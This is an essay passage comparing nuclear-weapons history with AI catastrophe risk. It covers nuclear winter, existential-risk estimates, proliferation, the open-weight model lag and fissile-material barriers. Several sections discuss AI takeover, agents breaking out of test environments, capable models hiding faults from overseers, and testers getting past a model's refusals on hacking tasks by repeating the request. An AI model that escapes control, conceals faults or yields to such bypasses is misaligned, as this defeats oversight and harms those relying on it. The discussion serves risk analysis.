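Blast, fire and fallout kill people near the targets and downwind of them. For everyone else, nuclear winter is the greater danger. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. Sunlight would warm the soot, making it rise further, and winds would spread it around the world. The soot would block part of the sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that weren't bombed.

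The most quoted death tolls come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who combined climate, crop and fishery models in 2022. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites their two main results: more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. The first three rows of the table cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war among the major powers.

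| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses the world population of 2010, about 6.7 billion, so even the worst case leaves roughly a billion people alive. It also assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to livestock. In the 47-million-tonne case, the same harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. Survivors of a nuclear war could not be relied on to do this, but much of the death toll would depend on what they did.

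Scientists also disagree about whether the soot would rise high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that studied such a war and reached opposite conclusions. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found that it would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in more detail and found that most of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it. When Reisner's group placed five million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, they got much the same cooling as earlier studies. So the groups disagree far more about how cities burn than about how the climate responds to soot.

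Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat that forming clouds release, and stopped the simulation too early. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists ran new simulations with a range of fuel loads and defended their wind speed, but agreed that the point about clouds needed more work.

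Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists in this dispute have tended to side with their employers since the 1980s. Weapons laboratories benefit if a nuclear first strike looks usable, and it would not be usable if it starved the attacker's own people. Ross criticizes the laboratories more than the universities, but concedes that neither side has been politically neutral.

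Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee ran no models of its own, left out fallout and did not choose between the two camps. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets. Its largest scenario involved 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia's worst case, because the committee assumed that each country would hold back half its stockpile. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own assessment in 2027.

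The death toll could differ by billions depending on which side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters much less for extinction, because even the scientists with the most pessimistic results expect some people to survive.

### One in a thousand

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk, estimates the remaining risk in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gives a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, for a combined risk of one in a thousand. He had expected a higher figure when he began his research. He changed his mind partly because the scientists now working on nuclear winter do not think it could cause extinction, although Carl Sagan, one of the first to study it, did. Ord also could not see why industrial society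 would collapse in New Zealand, which has a long coast to fish from and few targets worth bombing.

Most of Ord's remaining worry is about effects nobody has thought of. Scientists took 38 years after Hiroshima to propose nuclear winter, and they may have missed something else. A war could also end civilisation without killing everyone, and if the survivors never rebuilt it, that would also be an existential catastrophe. Ord reports that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. He leans towards recovery, because civilisation arose independently more than five times. The industrial revolution happened only once, though, so that step might be harder to repeat.

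Ord warns that his figures show only "the right order of magnitude" (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). A commenter in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks the nuclear figure is too high and most of the danger is indirect, since a war could lead to other catastrophes or to a permanent tyranny. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's response to other threats. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord repeats that there is no known scientific pathway from today's arsenals to extinction, but he expects the arsenals to grow.

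He puts the risk from AI at one in ten, a hundred times the nuclear figure. He gives a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they will lose control of the future if they do. So the dangerous event is about ten times as likely for AI as for nuclear weapons, and about ten times as likely to be final if it happens.

### Luck or severity

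This is a problem for pessimists who give two popular replies together: that humanity survived the bomb by luck, and that AI is worse because a nuclear war would have left survivors.

Suppose one person thinks the chance of full-scale nuclear war since 1945 was 50%, and another thinks it was 5%. If both accept Ord's 2% chance that such a war would cause existential catastrophe, the first gave humanity a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second gave it 99.9%. Humanity's continued existence is therefore almost no evidence for one estimate over the other. The absence of a full-scale war is somewhat stronger evidence for the lower estimate, since the second person thought it 95% likely and the first only 50%.

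A pessimist can hold both replies by being careful about what luck prevented. If the submarine B-59 had fired its torpedo and the war had spread, hundreds of millions of people might have died, perhaps billions, but humanity would very probably have survived. The pessimist can therefore say that luck prevented the worst disaster in history and that AI could cause a worse one. Calling the B-59 incident a narrow escape from extinction would contradict the claim that nuclear weapons could never have caused extinction.

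Optimists also lose some evidence, because surviving a threat that could not have killed everyone doesn't show that humanity can avoid extinction. They can still cite the record of peace as evidence of how well people avoid a disaster they can see coming. They can also count it in Mueller's favor that Schell and Sagan took extinction more seriously than later research supports. But scientists overlooked nuclear winter for decades, so experts have both overestimated and underestimated the dangers of the bomb.

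Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, don't rely on the argument that we survived nuclear weapons by luck. They write in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they are probably somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war, and keener than most on nuclear power and genetic engineering. They treat AI smarter than people as a special case because other technologies do not think for themselves or plot ways to escape. This makes it hard to dismiss them as people who fear every new technology, though they could still be wrong about AI.

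Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often argued that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard because people live in so many remote places. AISafety.info answers them in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*. A nuclear war ends and its soot eventually falls, but an AI that had taken control would keep building, and its factories and waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable even if it never hunted down the last survivors. The argument assumes that the AI takes control and does not care about people at all. If it cared slightly, it might leave them some room.

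### Mistakes that people survived

People have had a lot of practice with nuclear weapons. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a bomb does to a city, with terrible loss of life but no threat to the rest of the world. States have since conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests and corrected their designs as they went.

The designers were often badly wrong. At the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the chemist George Kistiakowsky expected a yield of about one kiloton and watched from a mound five miles away. The yield was 18.6 kilotons, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

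The worst error was the United States' test of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had expected only the lighter of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel to contribute much, but fast neutrons from the explosion also split the heavier one, which produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout sickened people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Everyone else could still learn from the mistake, and the designers did not repeat it.

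Trial and error had limits even with nuclear weapons. Tests could not have revealed nuclear winter, because the soot would come from burning cities and the tests took place over deserts and atolls.

### The test that nobody could repeat

Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

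*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts how Emil Konopinski showed before the Trinity test that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Hours before the test, Enrico Fermi still took joking bets on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, since the reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the most dangerous case, in which nuclei fuse whenever they come close enough to touch and every fusion releases the most energy it could. Even then, the losses exceeded the gain at every temperature. The margin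 narrowed as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that point. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that collisions between electrons and light would drain away still more energy.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent notes that the report contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly treated three chances in a million as the limit of acceptable risk. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. The report's conclusion left open the possibility that some more complicated kind of burning might occur,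 and recommended further work. Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled this out in 1979. They found that even the oceans would ignite only if the water contained about 20 times more heavy hydrogen than it does and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons.

Castle Bravo's designers were also experts doing careful calculations, but they went wrong because they overlooked a reaction. A similar oversight could have undermined the ignition argument. That argument was protected because the physicists assumed the worst wherever they were ignorant and checked that their answer stayed the same.

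### One chance with AI?

Pessimists say that advanced AI is like the ignition problem, except that nobody has a calculation showing it is safe. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault. If an AI able to overpower humanity turns out to have the wrong aims, it may prevent anyone from fixing it. Tests on weaker models provide limited evidence, because those models have never had a real opportunity to take over. The first model that has one must already be safe. Nobody has equations for an AI's aims like those for hot nitrogen, so nobody can assume the worst about every unknown and still show a margin of safety.

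Optimists reply that developers will not jump from harmless systems to all-powerful ones, so weaker systems will fail first and people will notice. This has begun to happen, with AI agents breaking out of their test environments in 2026. AISafety.info accepts that an attempted takeover could also fail halfway, and that would be a very clear warning. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI to nuclear winter, a spreading disruption of the systems people depend on, rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. If that comparison is right, people would have more time to react, although a slow disaster can still be hard to reverse.

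Both sides can accept that early failures will occur, but they disagree about whether fixing those failures would make later systems safe. Evidence about how much capability increases from one model to the next could help settle this. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the faults of one are a good guide to the faults of the next. If AI begins to speed up its own development, those increases may get larger, and a fix could be out of date before anyone has tested it.

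Another kind of evidence is whether developers can still detect faults as models improve. A weak system that tries to escape will usually get caught, but a stronger one might recognise that it would get caught and wait. A falling number of incidents could then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their models had become better at hiding it. Researchers can learn more by deliberately training a hidden fault into a model and asking a separate team to find it. The optimist's case becomes much stronger if such teams keep succeeding as models improve and old fixes hold in new models, while the pessimist's case becomes much stronger if the teams begin to miss faults.

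### Would a disaster be enough?

Visible failures help only if people respond to them. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%. He cites a Chatham House paper arguing that governments will coordinate only after a major crisis, but he thinks even that is too hopeful. He expects competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to continue after an AI Hiroshima.

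The nuclear record partly supports him. After Hiroshima, governments failed to agree on international control and built tens of thousands of warheads. The Bravo test did more good, because its fallout set off protests around the world and helped prompt Russell and Einstein's manifesto, but the ban on atmospheric tests came nine years later. Covid is a more recent example. Ord had expected a clear danger to unite people, but found that it did so for only a few months before the old divisions returned. He was also disappointed by how little Britain and the United States then spent on preparing for the next pandemic.

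The kind of disaster probably matters as much as its size. Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, which gave other states a reason to want one. If a person used AI to attack a city's power supply, rival governments might likewise conclude that AI works as a weapon and build more of it. If an AI escaped from its developer and did the same damage unasked, that would prove the product did not work, and its owners would have a selfish reason to stop. So an accident is most likely to produce restraint if the AI clearly disobeyed the people running it. Even then, people might treat surviving one disaster as proof that they could survive the next, as the volunteers in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments did with their near misses.

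## Did it help that few states had the bomb?

Only nine states have the bomb, and pessimists expect worse from AI partly because many more actors can obtain it. A larger group is more likely to include a careless or malicious actor, and one such actor can cause a disaster.

### What the number of actors does to the odds

Suppose each actor has a chance p of causing a disaster in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that all n actors avoid it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them causes it is

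1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, nine actors together have an 8.6% chance of disaster each year and fifty have a 39.5% chance.

An estimate of 1% per state per year is too high for nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states have had the bomb for roughly 500 years combined, and none has used it in war since Nagasaki. At 1%, the chance of that record would have been less than 1%. At 0.2%, it would have been about 37%, so 0.2% is a more reasonable estimate. At that rate, the chance of nuclear war each year would be 1.8% with nine nuclear states and 9.5% with fifty.

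The formula assumes that the actors are independent, which they aren't. Fear of retaliation can make a nuclear state more careful than it would be alone, and a crisis raises the risk for both sides at once. AI developers use similar methods, so they may all make the same mistake. If their failures always came together, fifty developers would be no more likely to cause a disaster than one. But a developer with more rivals has more reason to skip a safety test, so p rises with n.

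The formula also assumes that every actor is equally dangerous. If eight careful actors each have a yearly risk of 0.1% and one reckless actor has a risk of 5%, their combined risk is 5.8%. Adding 41 more careful actors would raise it to 9.5%, so the newcomers together add less risk than the one reckless actor. It is therefore hard to estimate risk from the number of actors without some idea of who they are, although a larger group is more likely to include a reckless one.

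### When everyone means well

Disaster can happen even if no one is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, the member who overestimates its value most can still impose it on everyone. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

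In their model the errors follow a bell curve. If the true value of the step is one standard deviation below zero, a single member has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one member makes this mistake is about 50% with four members and 79% with nine. Bostrom and colleagues propose that members hold back enough to cancel the effect, for instance by following a majority vote or by acting only when their own estimate is well above zero.

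One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge whether publication did harm.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly favour holding back. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply remember the cases that turned out well. The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block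 something good, such as a treaty that everyone has to ratify. Having more AI developers therefore makes a bad release more likely and a good agreement harder to reach.

The unilateralist's curse fits AI better than it fits nuclear war. Leaders don't usually think a nuclear strike would benefit humanity, but a developer can sincerely believe that a model is safe to release even if all its rivals disagree.

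### Kennedy's forecast

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said a president in the 1970s might have to face a world in which as many as 25 nations had the weapons (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He had earlier warned of 10, 15 or 20 nations with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). China became the fifth nuclear power in October 1964, and more than 60 years later there are nine.

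Kennedy's 1963 forecast, which looks like another failed prophecy for Mueller's list, was about what would happen if governments did too little. It included the words "unless we are successful", and he made it to explain why he was still pursuing a ban on nuclear tests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did quite a lot to limit the spread of the bomb. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. Supporters of the treaty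 say that inspections make cheating riskier and give governments less reason to build a bomb by showing them that their neighbours aren't building one.

This record partly reflects who signed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so some of the states most determined to have the bomb don't count against the treaty. Studies that try to separate the treaty's effect from its members' intentions disagree, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

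Alliances probably mattered at least as much. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programmes, but the United States, which they depended on for defence, pressed them to stop. Bell et al. (2023) argue that American policy helped keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow, but that the foundations of this policy are eroding as American power and legitimacy decline. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise links the treaty's success to decades in which two superpowers, and later one, dominated the world.

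Many states also turned out not to want the bomb very much. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Potter, in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, criticises later forecasts of a rush to nuclear weapons for neglecting research on why states had given them up. Kennedy may therefore have overestimated demand. If so, the treaty and the alliances prevented less proliferation than his figure of 25 suggests.

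The number of states with nuclear weapons could still grow. In May 2026, the third NPT review conference in a row ended without an agreed final document, according to SIPRI. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that in November, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty.

### Would more nuclear states have been more dangerous?

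The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that the bomb makes governments cautious, because even a weak state that has it can do unbearable damage to an attacker. He expected the governments of new nuclear states to feel the same fear as those of the old ones.

Scott Sagan, who had studied the American false alarms, disagreed with Waltz in a book they wrote together in 1995. Waltz treated a state as a single careful person, but Sagan pointed out that military organisations handle the weapons. Officers may favour attacking an enemy before it gets stronger, leave their own weapons exposed to attack, or hide accidents from their superiors. New nuclear states often have weaker civilian control over their armies and less money for safety, so Sagan expected them to make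 at least as many mistakes as the superpowers had.

India and Pakistan provide evidence for both sides. They tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year. The war stayed limited, as Waltz would expect. But Pakistan's generals may have started it because they thought their new bombs would protect them from a full Indian response, which is the kind of behaviour Sagan feared. In May 2025, according to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. That choice of targets supports Sagan, though SIPRI also reports that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation, which supports Waltz.

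The small number of nuclear states did not prevent the best-known near misses. The submarine B-59, Petrov's alarm, the false attack on NORAD's screens and the Norwegian rocket all involved Washington and Moscow, so they could have happened in a world with only two nuclear states.

Having few nuclear states probably helped more in regional wars. During the 1980s Iran and Iraq fired missiles at each other's cities, and Iraq used chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons on both sides might have ended that war early or made it far worse. If Kennedy's 25 nuclear states had existed from 1975, they and the earlier nuclear powers would by now have had the bomb for a combined total of about 1,350 years. At a 0.2% risk of nuclear war per state per year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 7% instead of 37%. Waltz could reply that the risk per state would have fallen as more of them had something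 to fear, but it would have needed to fall by almost two-thirds to offset the added risk from more nuclear states.

Pessimists have a reasonable case that having few nuclear states helped, though that doesn't explain how the superpowers survived each other. Even if Waltz was right about the bomb, his theory would give little reason for optimism about AI, because it depends on governments fearing retaliation, and that fear doesn't stop a developer from making an honest mistake.

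### About ten frontier developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have the highest scores in a table from the research group Epoch AI that runs to May 2026, followed by three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Adding DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and Amazon, which published a strong model on 1 December 2026, brings the total to about ten, roughly the number of nuclear states. A stricter definition of "near" would leave three or four developers.

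Other counts are much higher. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries, and notes that in 2023 firms built 51 notable models while governments built two. A notable model need not be a leading one, so this doesn't contradict the count of ten. Pessimists who say that "anyone" can build advanced AI are wrong about the frontier but closer to the truth about models slightly behind it.

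Frontier AI developers may even be easier to govern than the nine nuclear states. The US and Chinese governments could between them regulate all ten developers, whereas no government had legal authority over another's arsenal. Klyman and Piliero add that the two countries control more than two-thirds of the world's compute. But more firms can join the group without breaking or leaving a treaty like the NPT. Amazon, for example, needed money and engineers to join.

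### How quickly other people catch up

Much of the spread comes through open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can run and alter because their developers publish the internal parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that closed models held the top four places in a widely used ranking on 1 September, and open-weight models held the next four.

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares scores on a general index, and Epoch AI does the same with its own index. The British government's AI Security Institute tests only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from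 private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Source | Ability tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (best American model: 6 months) |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
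| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that familiar questions make some open-weight models look better than they are. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still well below the strongest closed American models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the true frontier could be longer than any of these figures.

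Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the nuclear case. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, with the help of spies, and Britain took seven. AI developers can catch up faster partly because they can train a model on a better model's answers.

### What a public release changes

ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its 2022 launch and 100 million within months, as Klyman and Piliero note. If one user in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, 100 million users would include about a hundred such people, almost none of whom could have got near a nuclear weapon.

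The developer of a closed model can at least watch for dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. Nobody can then say how many copies exist. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. In a newer result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

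Nuclear history has nothing quite like a downloadable model. The closest case is probably *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, but it gave readers a design without any fissile material, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a downloaded model.

These figures don't show that open-weight models could cause an existential catastrophe. Hacking a browser does far less harm than that, and a hundred would-be killers are only as dangerous as the tools they can get. The difference matters most if some future model lets anyone do enormous harm. Even if every frontier developer handled such a model carefully, an equally capable open-weight model would appear within a year at the current pace.

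### Many defenders

Releasing a model publicly also lets more people use it to defend themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect its systems during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

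Each claim seems right for some targets. A software company can find and fix a flaw once for all its customers, though they still have to install the fix. Defence is harder when it depends on millions of separate organisations, or when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case of this, since having more bombs did not make it easier to stop one from landing. AI helps defenders more than nuclear weapons did, which supports the optimist's case.

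The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, their developers can give hospitals, banks and software companies early access. AISI's estimate implies that defenders would have four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Governments could lengthen this period by restricting the release of weights. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't currently cover open-weight models.

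### One person's decision

Keeping the number of actors small also gives each of them more power. The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. During Richard Nixon's last days in office, his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out such an order, although he had no legal authority to stop one.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The company heads can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but they decide whether to release models that others could later use to cause harm on that scale. She notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, that members of Congress have proposed limits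 on it, and that some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

This complicates the case for making AI safer by reducing the number of developers. The formula includes how often a disaster happens but not how much power each actor has. If advanced AI gives its owner a large advantage, a world with one developer would have fewer accidents and races, but everyone else would depend on that developer's judgment and good intentions. With ten developers, a mistake is more likely, but rivals could notice it and oppose whoever made it.

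A second person's approval is easier to require for AI than for nuclear weapons. Presidents have sole authority to order a nuclear launch partly because missiles could arrive within half an hour, which leaves little time to consult anyone. A company that has finished training a model can wait weeks for an outside reviewer to agree before it publishes anything.

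## Was scarce bomb material the main barrier, and can AI chips be one?

Scarce fissile material helped keep the number of nuclear states down to nine. Whether scarce chips could hold back AI in a similar way depends on why uranium and plutonium were such an effective barrier.

### Making the material

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in weight. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the very fast chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers want about 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them using a difference in weight of about 1%.

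Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins faster than the speed of sound. Slightly more of the heavier molecules gather near the wall, and pipes draw off the lighter gas nearer the centre. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pass it through a long series of them. To get 25 kg of uranium-235 at bomb grade, a state would need about six tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 6,000 centrifuges of the type Pakistan first built, running for a year. About three-quarters of this work goes into reaching the level that power stations use, so a country that enriches uranium for its reactors has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

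Plutonium barely occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate it from the used fuel with acid and solvents. But the fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind thick shielding. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4%.

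The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts bomb material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235), or 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they weigh and sample. They also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for dust that would show how far the plant has enriched its uranium.

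The counting is not exact. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its records can be off by 80 kg even if none was stolen. That is ten significant quantities, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

### Designing a bomb from library books

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began a test called the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. It gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They could use only published sources. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment on paper, and the laboratory's weapons scientists told them what would have happened.

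They thought the Hiroshima bomb's design was too easy to be worth doing, so they chose implosion, the method of the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work and have a yield comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's.

The experiment did not require its participants to build the bomb or find the plutonium. Casting and machining plutonium takes skills that people don't easily learn from print, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites research on real weapons programmes which found that design information was often not enough. So the experiment shows that a lack of secret knowledge was not what held most countries back, though a lack of practical skill may have been part of the reason.

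The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and a lot of money, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently to look for uranium, and it tried to buy a warhead in Russia. It never got a bomb or the material for one. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground instead, killing more than a dozen people.

Scarcity explains much less about why some rich countries have no bomb. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home for its power programme, about a thousand significant quantities, and has not built a weapon with it. Scarce material was probably the main barrier for terrorists and poorer states, while countries like Japan mostly chose not to have the bomb.

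### If bombs had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without this barrier. In it, Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear chain reaction with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but other physicists would find it, and a ban on the materials would be hard to enforce because people already have them at home. Retaliation would not deter attackers who were willing to die. Bostrom thinks civilisation could hardly survive such a discovery unless governments watched everyone closely enough to stop attacks in preparation.

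Humanity was lucky that nuclear bombs are hard to make, since nobody arranged it and nobody knew it before the 1930s. This luck differs from the luck on the submarine B-59, which depended on who was standing on the conning tower that night. Uranium will be just as hard to enrich next year, so the barrier gives a dependable reason to expect that cults will keep failing to build bombs. It gives no reason to expect that the next dangerous technology will also need something scarce. An optimist who cites the nuclear record as proof of human restraint should therefore exclude whatever is explained by the difficulty of making bomb material.

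### The Khan network

The material barrier also weakened as enrichment technology spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that supplied Urenco, a European enrichment company. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of firms that made the parts. Pakistan could produce bomb-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Khan then used his contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also got plans for a warhead. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

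Khan's customers still found it hard to make the material. Libya spent years and a lot of money but never had a working enrichment plant. Iran got its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor level until 2006. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor for its first test, in 2006. Four years later, it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a centrifuge hall it had built after expelling inspectors. His hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges.

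Centrifuges weakened the barrier even for states that never dealt with Khan. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushed uranium gas through porous membranes in enormous buildings and used about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges do. A centrifuge plant is small enough to hide, and Iran put one inside a mountain. But the amount of material in a bomb has fallen only slightly, from about 6 kg of plutonium at Nagasaki to perhaps 4 kg in a good modern design. The nuclear barrier has lasted largely because physics sets a minimum amount of material that engineers can't reduce much.

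### Chips in place of uranium

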